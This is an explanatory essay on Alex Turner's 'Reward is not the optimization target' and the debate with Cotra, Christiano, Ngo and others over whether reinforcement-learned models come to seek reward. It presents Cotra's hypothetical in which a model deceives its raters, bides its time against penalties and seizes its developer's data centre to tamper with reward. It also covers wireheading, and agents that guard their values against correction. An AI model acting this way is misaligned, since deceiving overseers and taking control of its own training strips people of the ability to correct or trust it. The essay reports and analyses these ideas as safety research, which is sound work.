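# Alex Turner's "Reward is not the optimization target" and the debate over reward-seeking AI

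## Before the dispute: how reward trains a model, and Cotra's story of Alex (to July 2022)

Reinforcement learning trains computer systems by scoring what they do. The system takes an action, a person or a program gives the action a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. AI companies use this method to turn language models into assistants and agents. AI safety researchers disagree about whether a system trained this way will come to pursue reward for its own sake, deceiving the people who score it or seizing control of the scoring machinery to get more.

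Two pieces from July 2022 define the disagreement. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Ajeya Cotra (2022) described a fictional model named Alex that learns from reward and eventually overthrows its makers. The same month, the alignment researcher Alex Turner (no connection with the fictional Alex) published *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that reward changes what a system computes and does not by itself produce a system that wants reward.

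### How reward changes a policy

A system's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and in practice it is a neural network. A chatbot's network takes in the conversation so far and produces the next piece of text, which is the action. The grader scores the action, and can be a human rater, an automatic test, or a second network (a reward model) that imitates human raters. The training algorithm then changes the policy network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. This change is called the update.

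The basic update goes back to Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, and methods of this family go by the name of policy gradient. In its plainest form it reads:

change in weights = step size × reward × gradient of log π(action taken | observation)

Here π is the probability the policy gave to the action it took, and the gradient is the direction to nudge the weights to raise that probability. Engineers choose the step size, which is a small constant.

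A simple policy might have a single weight, the log-odds (or logit) of choosing action A over action B. The weight starts at 0, so each action has a 50% chance. If the policy picks A, the gradient is one minus the probability of A, or 0.5. With a step size of 0.1 and a reward of 1, the logit rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the probability of A rises to about 51.25%. With a reward of 0, the logit doesn't change. If A always earns 1 and B always earns 0, the probability of A reaches 90% after roughly a hundred rewarded choices.

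Many versions subtract a baseline from the reward, usually an estimate of the reward the policy would get on average. With a baseline of 0.5, a reward of 0 for choosing A does change the policy, lowering the probability of A to about 49.4%.

Reward is a multiplier in this equation. It sets the size and sign of a change to the policy after the policy has acted. The equation doesn't require the network to receive the reward as an input, and once training has stopped, engineers could delete the reward code without changing any of the network's choices. A designer can feed past rewards in as observations, but Cotra's sketch of Alex, in her *Appendices* to the story, leaves them out. Alex's network takes in a screen image, its previous internal state and some stored memories. It outputs the next keystroke along with a prediction of the final reward, which Cotra adds as a training exercise. Even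 without reward as an input, a network can learn a good deal about reward from having to predict it, or from reading about reinforcement learning.

When a single reward arrives after thousands of actions, the algorithm has to determine which ones to strengthen. This is called credit assignment. Williams's version for such episodes adds up the gradients for every step and multiplies the total by the reward, so a blunder in the middle of a winning game gets the same multiplier as the move that won it. The update also adjusts whatever internal computation produced the action. A network that writes correct code by working through the problem receives the same reward as one that writes the same code by guessing what the test will check.

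Williams also proved that the average update never points away from higher expected reward. Reinforcement learning therefore "maximizes reward" in the sense that training moves toward policies that score well. The theorem does not establish what those policies compute internally.

### The earlier picture: agents that maximize reward

Before 2022, most writing on the subject did not distinguish the training process from the trained system. The standard textbook is Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, and its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes rewards as special numbers that the agent seeks to maximize over time. After some examples (a robot that earns a point for each empty can it collects, a chess program that earns one for winning), the chapter states flatly that "the agent always learns to maximize its reward." In context, this is advice to engineers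 to choose the reward carefully, because the agent will learn to do whatever earns it. The chapter also stipulates that the reward is computed outside the agent, which cannot change the computation at will. This stipulation is harmless for the textbook's purposes, since a chess program cannot alter the code that scores it.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote that reinforcement-learning methods typically involve "creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal." He argued that such a system inherently tends toward wireheading as it becomes more intelligent, and that reinforcement learning therefore looks unpromising. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner quoted the passage to attack it.

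Wireheading means getting reward by acting directly on the reward signal instead of doing the task the signal is supposed to track. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) traces the idea to a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner let a rat push a bar that sent current through a wire to the reward centre of its brain. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 12* presents wireheading as one of the failures Bostrom lists, in which an AI satisfies its goal literally but in a way nobody intended. If the goal is a high signal, the most direct way to achieve it is to manipulate the signal.

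Formal results pointed the same way. Hibbard describes the "delusion box" of Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau (2011), a device that lets an agent raise the reward it observes; they showed that reinforcement-learning agents will choose to use it. Everitt and Hutter (2016) likewise argued that such agents have an incentive to shortcut the reward sensor, and proposed a different design to avoid this. These results concern idealized agents that, by definition, choose whichever action has the highest expected reward. For such an agent, wireheading follows almost directly once the signal is within reach. The results don't show whether policy-gradient training of a neural network produces such an agent, a step that Bostrom's passage covers only with the word "typically".

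Turner guesses at how the step came to look obvious. In his account, control theorists in the 1950s reasonably spoke of minimizing cost, reinforcement-learning researchers were saying by the 1990s that the point was to maximize reward, and Bostrom repeated the phrase as a description of the trained machine. The textbook's wording does show how easily a statement about the purpose of training can be taken as a statement about the trained machine.

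### Magma trains Alex

Cotra's story moved the worry from idealized agents to the kind of training that companies were already doing. In the story, a company called Magma wants a model that can do a scientist's desk work. The model, Alex, sees a computer screen and responds with keystrokes. Magma first trains it to predict text and video, then to imitate people at their computers, and then uses reinforcement learning on a wide range of work, including mathematics puzzles, strategy games, software, answering questions and business advice. Most rewards come from people's judgments of the results, and some come from automatic measures such as a game score. Cotra calls this "human feedback on diverse tasks", or HFDT, and chose it because every ingredient existed in 2022, so Magma would need more scale, more money and harder tasks, but no new ideas.

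The argument is conditional on three assumptions:

- Racing forward: companies train the most powerful models they can, without stopping short of models that could defeat all of humanity.
- HFDT scales far: bigger models and harder tasks are enough, with no change of method, to reach models that advance science and technology on their own.
- Naive safety effort: companies work hard on everyday behaviour and take only the most obvious precautions against a takeover.

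If all three assumptions hold, Cotra thinks a takeover by misaligned AI is more likely than not. She considers the second plausible enough to study. She adopts the other two to see what would happen without special precautions, and says she is not asserting them.

By the end of training, Alex has situational awareness, meaning it can reason about being a model, how Magma trains it and the people who rate it. Cotra treats this awareness as a matter of degree. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could say that it was a language model but could not use that fact consistently. Dogs seem to understand that stealing food is safer when nobody is looking. Alex is more like an English student who knows exactly how a professor's politics affect the marks. It can develop this awareness without a flash of insight, because it reads technical papers, writes training code and works with its raters every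 day, and Magma has good commercial reasons to teach it what it is.

Raters also make mistakes. When they believe something false and Alex knows better, the honest answer scores worse. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the sun, it would score better by keeping quiet. In milder cases, Alex could use flattery, which works on most people, or improve the daily efficiency of Magma's supply chain, which managers notice, while making it less resilient to rare shortages, which they don't. Cotra uses "playing the training game" to mean knowingly doing whatever scores well, even against what the trainers intend. She does not regard a few white lies in the laboratory as a catastrophe, since students and employees tell them all the time, but she worries that Alex has learned some strategy other than plain honesty and that it may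 carry over badly to higher stakes.

Magma's obvious fixes change how Alex games its training but don't stop it. Better raters still have blind spots, and exploiting them is still the best-scoring strategy. If Magma stages temptations and penalizes Alex for giving in, Alex becomes warier of traps. But if Alex finds a software flaw that no human yet knows enough to recognize, it can be fairly sure that Magma did not plant it.

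### Would training find this strategy?

Cotra writes that Alex is "incentivized" to play the training game, and a footnote explains that this means only that Alex would get more reward for it than for the alternatives. She acknowledges that whether training would actually produce that behaviour is a separate question. She argues that a policy of constant honesty can at best earn as much reward as one that watches for chances to be rewarded for deception, and that it earns less if even a few training situations offer such chances. She also thinks it would be rash to bet that gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts the weights) is strong enough to build a world-changing model but too weak to find the deceptive policy.

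The *Appendices* discuss several reasons for hope, including an analogy with children. Adults teach children not to steal at an age when they are bad at it and easy to catch, and most of them still don't steal as adults, even when they could get away with it. Alex might similarly develop an aversion to clever tricks early on and keep it. Cotra doubts that the aversion would survive steady, substantial rewards for deception. She also doubts the analogy, because Alex has read an enormous amount, including papers on reinforcement learning, before it receives its first reward, and might settle on maximizing reward almost at once.

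This is the weakest step in the story. It rests on a general expectation about gradient descent, and Cotra had no measurements to support it, since by her account the models of 2022 lacked the awareness and creativity to play the training game. She said her view would shift if researchers could show that a model can recognize red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict in advance that it would approach purple ones instead. They would have to repeat this many times in different domains. She expected hardly anyone to think this feasible.

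### Alex takes control

Once Alex passes its safety tests, Magma connects hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to the internet and sets them to research. Their work improves computer chips and training methods, so Magma can run more and better copies, which do more research. The people at Magma are soon like someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. They keep sending rewards but base them on coarse signs, such as whether profits are rising.

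Suppose first that Alex keeps doing what it learned in the laboratory, making creative plans to get high reward. While people control the rewards, Alex cannot always get the maximum, because people make mistakes and training only works if a better result can still earn more. If Alex controlled the rewards, it could always get the maximum. Cotra argues that this holds for different meanings of "reward". If Alex cares about the number recorded in Magma's data centre, it can seize the building, edit the number and defend it (a case of reward tampering, or changing the reward mechanism itself). If Alex cares about certain people entering a high score, it can take them hostage. If it cares about those people believing it is doing well, it can show them fabricated records or alter their beliefs with drugs or surgery. At some point, a takeover becomes likely enough to succeed that it has higher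 expected reward than carrying on. Cotra stresses that Alex would be generalizing well, applying a skill from the laboratory to a new setting, so making models better at generalizing would not help.

In her second branch, Cotra no longer supposes that Alex cares about reward as such. She finds it very plausible that Alex would instead have something like a complicated alien psychology, with motives that arose chaotically from its training. Humans developed in a similar way, since evolution selected them for genetic fitness and they ended up wanting sex, companionship, money and prestige. Magma would then be trying to keep control of a technologically advanced alien species, deciding which of its members continue to exist and sending signals meant to reshape their minds. Cotra argues that whatever the aliens want, they are likely to get more of it without Magma in charge, because control would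 bring them security, resources and the freedom to keep their motives.

If Alex had wanted to help people and had acted on this simply and openly, it would have lost reward in the laboratory, and training would have worn away either the goal or the habit of acting on it. An Alex that still had the goal at the end must have played the training game. Its record would look just like that of a model with quite different aims, so the record gives Magma no reason to expect kind motives. Cotra allows that helpfulness has an advantage over an arbitrary goal like making paperclips because it earned reward early on, but so did drives to understand things or to finish tasks quickly. She also points out that humans under another group's near-absolute control would not have to be psychopaths to revolt. Moral scruples might limit the damage Alex does in a takeover, but they would have to be very particular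 and extreme to make it leave humans in charge.

An objection to the idea that models want reward therefore applies to the first branch but leaves much of the second unaffected. The second branch does require Alex's motives to be broad and long-range enough for control of the future to serve them, and a set of narrow habits would not be enough. Cotra gets this from her premise that Magma deliberately trains for ambitious, open-ended planning. Alex also still plays the training game in the second branch, and a footnote in the *Appendices* explains why. A model with some lasting aim of its own does better if the future contains more models like it, and a high recorded reward makes that more likely, so Alex can seek reward as a means without caring about it as an end.

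Alex might also move too early and get caught. On the naive-safety assumption, Magma responds with large negative rewards, searches old logs for similar behaviour to penalize, and trains Alex on staged versions of the same opportunity. Cotra expects the misbehaviour that Magma can detect to drop dramatically. But Alex could equally well learn from these penalties never to misbehave this way, or only to avoid it where people could find out and punish it later. The second lesson gets Alex more reward whenever it can misbehave safely. The penalties therefore favour waiting for a safe opportunity, and Alex is never penalized for a coup quick enough to stop anyone from changing the rewards.

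### What Cotra claimed for the story

Cotra calls the scenario very unlikely in its exact form. In 2022 she mainly expected slower progress, more division of labour between models, and no clear boundary between laboratory and deployment. She thought the simplifications made little difference to the conclusion. She put the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that sets off an explosion in science and technology, arriving within ten years at more than 5%. She was not confident even in the narrow conditional claim.

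Cotra told the story because she thought the ordinary incentives of the industry would not catch the problem. Training on human feedback, with routine safety work, seemed good enough to fix offensive speech, erratic actions and most of the other faults that keep a product off the market. A company could care sincerely about safety, fix all of that, and still release Alex. She also did not expect experience to settle the argument in time, because researchers would see the same pattern whether safety training was working or the stronger models had learned to anticipate the tests. In either case, they would see unintended behaviours in weaker models, train them out, and find fewer and fewer in stronger ones.

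## What Turner argued, and the shard theory behind it (2022 to 2023)

Before *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner wrote a doctoral thesis on the theory of reinforcement learning and, by his own account, still believed that trained agents try to maximize reward. He says conversations with Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, challenged his assumptions, and that he isn't sure who first had the idea. The essay is part of *Shard Theory*, a sequence by Pope, Turner and colleagues that began on 14 July 2022. In the comments on the essay, Turner said he had considered combing through Cotra's story for points of disagreement.

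Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and also reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. The definition concerns only the agent's choices, so an agent can meet it without representing reward internally or searching for ways to get it.

The essay contains three claims that need different kinds of support. One is that the definition of "reinforcement learning" does not imply that a trained system will pursue reward. The policy-gradient update is enough to show this, since reward enters it only as a multiplier on a change to the weights. Anyone who expects a particular system to pursue reward therefore needs a reason based on how that system was trained.

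Turner also claims that engineers are wrong to read a reward function as a statement of goals. Most of them, he thinks, take a reward for tidying a room as a measure of how much a tidy room is worth. He would call it a reinforcement schedule, a rule for when to strengthen routines such as recognizing trash, moving toward it and picking it up. In his phrase, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent." A designer who accepts this thinks less about which outcomes deserve high reward and more about what the network will be computing when it receives reward. The difference is partly one of emphasis, because a reward function also ranks policies by their average reward, and training tends to move toward higher-ranked policies.

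Finally, Turner predicts that trained agents will probably not care primarily about reward for its own sake. This prediction could be false even if he is right about definitions and reward functions. He does expect agents to have some weaker, secondary values around reward, though he calls the model behind this expectation "weakly held".

### Pizza, trash and blue walls

Turner's main example is a person who goes for pizza with friends after work. The taste of a bite triggers reward in the brain, and credit assignment makes the thoughts that led to the bite more likely next time. Those thoughts were about the company, the nearby shop, paying at the till and lifting the slice, not about reward. A diner who was thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" would strengthen that thought instead, and could gradually become someone who cares about reward itself. Turner concludes that the most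 direct way to become a reward optimizer is to already be making decisions for the sake of reward.

Much then depends on the computations the learner starts with. Turner notes that pretraining a language model before reinforcement learning changes these "in a way which I have not yet tried to analyze." This is a large gap, because companies build their assistants this way, and Cotra's Alex is trained on text about reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward.

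The original essay also overstated what credit assignment does. Turner had written that reward reinforces "antecedent computations", meaning whatever the network computed on the way to the reward. But a network starts training with random weights and hardly any useful computations to strengthen, and it still learns. One reader asked how GPT-3 could have started using the meanings of words if training only strengthened what was already there. On 15 November 2022 Turner withdrew the general claim. In the revised text, reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, which can require new computations. Turner kept a weaker claim in a footnote, that training changes a network more easily in ways that use concepts it already has. For example, an agent that runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can learn to run from large furry animals. Under the corrected account, a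 network that starts without reward-focused thoughts is less likely to develop them, but it still could.

In his next example, Turner replaces the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" because he suspects that the pleasant associations of "reward" mislead people. A person trains a robot by pressing a cognition-updater button whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot later works out, correctly, that pressing the button itself would strengthen its decision to press it. Turner argues that it still has no motive to do so, because its training has strengthened routines for finding and grabbing trash, and its decisions come from those routines.

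The robot may even have a motive to avoid the button. If it cares about putting trash away and foresees that pressing the button would make it care about the button, it can also foresee that less trash will get put away. Almost any goal gives an agent this kind of reason to prevent changes to the goal. Turner thinks people usually don't wirehead because they care about things like dogs and don't want to become someone who no longer does. Pope adds in a footnote that the robot would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. He classes this as power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. People would lose control of the button in either case, and Pope's scenario fits the branch of Cotra's story in which Alex has motives of its own.

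Turner grants that the order of events matters. If the robot bumps into the button early in training, credit assignment will make it press the button again. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the effects of pressing it.

One objection is that the robot might think "putting this away will lead to reward" from the beginning, and have that thought strengthened. Turner replies that if the room has blue walls, the robot might just as well think "putting this away will lead to the wall being blue". He sees no reason to single out either thought in advance.

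I don't think the comparison quite works as an argument about reward in general, and the essay's own caveats partly explain why.

A thought about the blue wall gives the robot no reason to tidy rather than idle, since the wall is blue either way, but an accurate thought about reward does. Reward, unlike the wall, is also common to every task. Turner grants that when training covers many tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, all of them may strengthen reward-focused thinking, while each strengthens its own special skills only narrowly. He answers that such training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

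### Does selecting for reward produce reward optimizers?

A common argument for expecting reward optimizers is that training selects for high reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing organisms that pursue it, an example Cotra also uses. Selecting for something therefore doesn't guarantee an agent that wants it. The example doesn't settle how likely reward optimizers are, and Turner acknowledges this, saying the selection argument would be too weak on its own even if reinforcement learning did produce them. Evolution also differs from training a language model, because our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness to aim at, while a language model can have a concept of reward.

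His more concrete reply is that selecting for reward also selects for whatever always accompanies it. Suppose an agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Selecting for reward then selects equally strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects, so the training record can't be used to distinguish an agent that wants reward from one that wants red things. This holds exactly only while getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching a red object always happen together. Paul Christiano's reply to Turner starts from the case where a grader makes mistakes, so some behaviour earns reward without achieving the goal.

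Turner also draws on human psychology, and some of that evidence counts against him. He writes that the strongest remaining evidence for agents that value reward is that some people strongly value it and many seem to value it weakly. In a footnote, he guesses that most people would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure, unless they were very hungry. This choice closely resembles the one in his definition of a reward optimizer. However, he doesn't equate pleasure with the brain's reward signal, and one such choice doesn't establish a reliable pattern.

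### Exploration and the blueberry

Reinforcement learning does have theorems that guarantee convergence to a policy with the highest possible reward. Turner explains them using value iteration, an algorithm that keeps a table with an estimated value for every state (every situation the agent could be in) and repeatedly updates each entry:

value of a state = the highest, over the available actions, of (reward + γ × value of the next state)

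The discount γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and there are five rooms in a row, where entering the last one earns a reward of 100 and ends the task. The first pass gives the fourth room a value of 100. Later passes give the third room 90, the second 81 and the first about 73. An agent in the first room will now walk toward the reward.

Turner replaces the last room with cocaine on the other side of the world. If the theorems applied to people, a person's learning algorithm could force them to travel there and become an addict. They don't apply because they require value iteration to sweep through every state, or an algorithm that learns from experience to keep trying every action in every state. A robot that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself, so real agents won't explore like that, and they may never try wireheading. The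 theorems therefore don't guarantee that a real agent will find a large reward, though it might still find one by luck or predict one without trying it.

In the discussion under the essay, Turner described an agent that avoids a large reward because it predicts how the reward would change it. The agent has always received a reward of 1 for raspberries. A maze now contains a blueberry that carries a reward of 100. The agent understands its training well enough to see that getting the blueberry would make it seek blueberries, so it would get fewer raspberries. It therefore stays out of the maze, and training never reinforces getting the blueberry.

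The policy-gradient update shows how this could work. Suppose the agent enters the maze with probability p, finds the blueberry whenever it enters, and takes a raspberry when it doesn't. The average change in its log-odds of entering is then the step size × 99 × p × (1 − p). This is about 25 times the step size at p = 0.5, about a ten-thousandth of the step size at one in a million, and zero at p = 0. Standard policies never reach exactly zero, so with enough attempts the agent would get a blueberry and learn from it. Turner's agent has to keep p low enough that this doesn't happen before training ends.

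One participant in the discussion called this a bizarre combination of abilities. An agent that can predict how the blueberry would change it can also predict the 100 points, and a sensible planner would get them. The participant was willing to bet that EfficientZero, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and plans with it, would take the blueberry.

Another reader defended Turner by pointing out that a planner also relies on a learned value function, which estimates how promising a situation is. A chess program uses one to choose a promising line when it can't yet see checkmate. If past experience with raspberries has shaped this estimate, an agent could predict a large reward from a plan and still rate the plan poorly. The objector answered that EfficientZero keeps correcting its value function toward the rewards it predicts. Each better plan it discovers is like the blueberry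 in the example, and if it avoided all such plans it would never improve. Nobody in the exchange tested this experimentally. The objection seems right for planners built like EfficientZero, and Turner's example requires an agent whose value estimates lag behind its reward predictions.

In 2022 Turner thought the essay's key lessons applied to model-based agents, which plan using a model of their environment, although he expected the setup to affect which values they develop. On 18 September 2023 he added a note narrowing the essay's scope to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly without planning from a model. These include REINFORCE, Williams's 1992 algorithm, and PPO, a later method that companies have used to train language models. The note excludes EfficientZero, which is model-based, but a large network trained with policy-gradient methods might still learn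 to plan internally.

### The formal case for wireheading

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about agents that do plan for reward. They analysed an idealized agent that has to infer its goal from what it observes. In their article for the public, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* (The Conversation), they imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent's past rewards fit equally well with the hypothesis that reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that it is the number the camera reads. The agent can test these by putting paper showing a different number in front of the camera. Its reward matches the paper, so from then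 on it maximizes the number the camera reads, and it would use all the energy it could get to protect the camera.

The argument assumes that the agent has no strong built-in convictions about which hypothesis is true, that the test sacrifices little reward, and that the agent can become powerful enough to beat humans. It also assumes a planner that aims at reward. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes reinforcement learning as a program that learns how its actions lead to rewards and then selects actions to maximize them. Like the earlier formal results on wireheading, this leaves open whether training a network produces such a program. Turner had already made the same point about AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of a perfect reward-maximizer. He said AIXI would kill everyone and wirehead, but he knew of no real training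 method that approaches it as systems become more capable.

### Shard theory

If agents don't learn to want reward, a theory of training should explain what they do learn to want. Pope and Turner proposed an answer in *The shard theory of human values* on 4 September 2022, by which time Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). CHAI's summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), describes a shard as a "contextually activated" influence on decisions, formed by reinforcement. In its example, a person sees a friend smile, which activates the brain's reward centre. Credit assignment then strengthens and generalizes the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Over time, this builds a shard that favours friendship in similar situations.

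Pope and Turner assume that the brain's cortex starts out more or less random and learns both by predicting its own inputs and by reinforcement. Their example of an early shard is a baby's liking for juice. The taste of sugar triggers reward, which strengthens whatever got the juice into the baby's mouth. As the baby learns more about the world, the shard usually attaches to the concept of juice rather than to the taste alone or to the reward.

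Shards affect actions by making "bids" to a planner, the part of the mind that makes plans. If calling up a memory of juice has tended to produce plans that end in juice, reinforcement will have trained the juice shard to call it up at useful moments. The shard itself doesn't need to plan. Several shards can be active at once, so a baby might reach for a bottle, turn to an interesting adult, and then go back to the bottle.

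Some shards become more like agents, pursuing a goal across many situations. A person who values health may walk home by a route that avoids the candy shop. The candy shard then has fewer chances to activate and be reinforced, and it gradually loses influence. This is how shard theory explains why an agent protects its existing values. The trash robot avoids its button and the raspberry agent avoids the maze for similar reasons.

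The theory predicts that people have many values, which depend on context and sometimes conflict. The forum entry *Shard Theory* suggests that sophisticated shards might negotiate with one another, which could help explain akrasia (acting against one's own better judgement) and how moral reflection changes people's values. Twin studies pose a difficulty for the theory because they find that genes account for part of the variation in people's values and biases. The theory does allow genes to affect what the brain rewards, which could produce some of this variation.

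*Shard Theory: An Overview*, from August 2022, applies the same ideas to people and to machine-learning models. According to the theory, a trained network should pick up values tied to things that accompanied reward in training, and the order of its early experiences should have a lasting effect. Supporters hope that engineers could learn to predict these effects and choose a training schedule that produces good values, even if nobody can write down a reward function that is safe to maximize. Turner developed this in a later essay, which, according to CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), criticized the common plan of capturing what people want in a training objective and then getting an AI to care only about that objective. He argued that each step adds a serious, unnecessary difficulty or relies on an unnecessary assumption.

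Shard theory's main weakness is that it has no precise definition of a shard. A sympathetic researcher outside the group made this criticism in December 2022, and added that there was no procedure for finding shards in a network. The theory also didn't specify what form the bids take, how much weight each one gets or how the planner combines them. Without these details, it is too easy to explain any behaviour after the fact by supposing there was a shard for it. Turner has objected that the theory does restrict what to expect, and that "a shard made me do it" won't explain just anything. But he later wrote that he had got stuck and burned out before taking the theory beyond its basics, and that he hadn't experimentally confirmed some of his basic suspicions about real systems.

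## The replies, and how Turner revised the claim (2022 to early 2026)

Paul Christiano, who had led early work at OpenAI on training language models with human feedback, replied in the comments under *Reward is not the optimization target*. He agreed that a trained policy is probably not a pure optimizer of anything. But he argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to score better than trying to do the task. Because gradient descent selects for policies that score well, he expected that over time it would favour policies that choose actions this way.

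The two strategies score differently because graders make mistakes. Turner's red-goal example assumes that reward and the goal always go together, which Christiano thought would almost never happen in practice. Unless designers take extraordinary care with the reward signal, scores won't always match the quality of the work. An agent can therefore learn the difference between the task and the reward from ordinary training data, without discovering a reward button.

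A toy calculation shows how much this advantage might matter. Suppose a network can either do the task honestly or work out what the grader will reward. Honest work earns 1 in 95% of episodes and 0 in the rest, because the grader makes mistakes, while the grader-focused strategy always earns 1. If p is the probability that the network uses the grader-focused strategy, the average change in its log-odds per episode is the step size × 0.05 × p × (1 − p). With a step size of 0.1, a network that starts at p = 50% reaches 90% after about 2,700 episodes, while one that starts at one in a million needs about 200 million. Real networks are far more complicated, but Christiano's argument is much stronger if the network already has some tendency to think about its grader.

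Turner answered that Christiano had explained, possibly well, why something should happen, but not the mechanism that would make it happen. He also thought reinforcement learning differed from supervised learning, because in supervised learning the data contain the right output and each update points toward it, while a reinforcement learner's own behaviour determines what data it gets. He said his claim was mostly about exploration and agents that influence their own training, like the agent that stays away from the blueberry.

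He also argued that an agent rewarded for leaving a maze must learn to tell exits from walls, because moving right only helps when the exit is on the right. But, he said, nothing comparable pushes it to represent the memory location where its reward is stored. This seems right for a maze, but when a human rater decides the reward, the rater's beliefs predict the score much as the exit's location does in the maze. The same reasoning suggests that a network would learn to represent those beliefs.

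One reader defended Turner by repeating his point that different motives can leave the same reward record, so predicting that an agent will take reward without doing the task requires some further reason. Christiano's reason was that the grader makes mistakes, and he called a match between reward and task completion in practice an extremely strong condition. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, replied that the two may only need to match early on. During that period, an agent might come to like finishing tasks and become self-aware enough to protect that preference before the mistakes start to matter. Byrnes would still have softened Turner's claim from "won't" to "won't necessarily" try to maximize reward.

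The weakest step in Cotra's story is the inference that gradient descent would find the strategy of playing the training game because that strategy scores best. Christiano gave a reason to expect that it would, at least for systems that already understand their graders, but he did not show that such a system would value reward for its own sake.

### Ngo, Cotra and what a model learns first

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, took a position between Turner and Cotra in a post later in 2022. He expected reward to be a hard goal to learn because it is abstract and policies don't observe it the way they observe text or video. Training might eventually produce that goal, but perhaps only after AI systems had become superhuman. He also found it hard to say what the goal would mean outside training. A deployed model that wanted reward might devote itself to persuading people to add its current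 work to the training data, and people would notice this. But Ngo took the possibility more seriously than Turner did, because companies do reinforce policies for getting reward.

Christiano thought this objection was fair against the claim that AI will definitely seize power to get reward, but weak against giving that outcome a 50% chance. Companies can train on a random sample of a model's deployed work, so a model could always estimate how much reward the current episode would get if the company picked it for training. The model wouldn't learn to misbehave to get picked, because misbehaving would lower its reward on the episodes the company did pick.

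In his account, the model does the task, people come to believe it did, they enter a high score, and the algorithm strengthens the behaviour. Because people make mistakes, a model whose only goal is to do the task will do worse in training than one whose goal is a good verdict from them. The second model can also improve the verdict by taking control of what people see. Christiano was more persuaded by another objection, that a mixture of rules of thumb might score almost as well as deliberate reward-seeking. He didn't think such a mixture would lead to a takeover in the same way.

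Cotra replied that her story had covered reward both as an end and as a means from the start. She put the chance that a model like Alex would care about some version of reward at roughly 50%, because the idea seemed natural and easy for a model to grasp. She had also thought that caring about reward was the best case for a model that plans strategically. Ngo objected that a policy could simply learn human values. Cotra conceded that "best case" was an oversimplification, but said that a model that wants reward has in a sense generalized "correctly" from its training. She added that a model that generalized incorrectly might turn out better for people, but only by luck.

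"Correctly" here means in line with what the training process scored. Correct behavior in this sense distinguishes wanting reward from other motives only to the extent that the grader's mistakes have ruled those motives out. If the mistakes are rare, or if the model's other habits produce good enough behavior when they occur, wanting to do the task fits the training record nearly as well.

Another participant argued that reward usually arrives after the decision, whereas an agent can see a gold coin, a finish line or an opponent's king in check when it chooses. Credit assignment can therefore lead the agent to care about these things early on. If it later learns to predict reward accurately, it already cares about coins or finish lines, so it has no reason to replace them with reward and, like the trash robot, has a reason not to.

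This is a good account of a network that starts from nothing, but it fits Alex less well, because Alex knows about reward before reinforcement learning begins. An agent can also act on a prediction of something it hasn't received yet, as people do when they work for a salary. The participant allowed for this, saying that reward would most easily become the main goal if the model based its decisions on an accurate reward-predictor before it based them on anything else.

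Turner and Christiano also disagreed over the evidence from humans. Turner argued that humans learn partly by reinforcement and care about many things besides reward, so other reinforcement learners probably will too. Christiano replied that evolution could have added many other mechanisms to make people care about the outside world, and that the human case moved his odds by less than 10%. Turner later estimated that if reinforcement learners usually cared about reward, humans would have only about a 20% chance of caring about the real world as they do. On that estimate, the human case could shift the odds by up to a factor of five. Someone asked whether a person who cared only about the good feeling of having children would die to save them. Turner answered "probably not" and counted this as a small point for Christiano.

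Toward the end, Ngo said that he and the others had partly misunderstood each other. He doubted only that a model would come to want reward for its own sake across its whole future. He found it plausible that a model would want reward within its current episode, or would pursue reward to serve other long-term goals.

### Whether the case depends on the word "reward"

The argument came up again in 2024, after Turner's memo against common arguments for AI risk. A commenter asked him whether Cotra's case came down to subtle word games, and he said that a substantial portion of it did. He thought Cotra relied heavily on the word "reward" to predict how a model would behave in new situations, and that without it she would find it harder to justify singling out particular long-term goals.

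Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, disagreed. He thought Cotra had been reasonably careful, because she had considered several things that "maximize reward" might mean. He said her argument would still hold if one replaced "reward" with "thing that resulted in reinforcement".

Greenblatt's substitution answers the charge about wording. It also makes the remaining difficulty easier to see, because many things lead to reinforcement, including finishing the task. Cotra's first branch needs a motive that a takeover would satisfy better than people could, such as a high recorded score or a rater's approval, and a wish to finish tasks properly doesn't obviously fit. The case for expecting the more dangerous motives comes from Christiano's argument about graders' mistakes, which doesn't depend on the wording.

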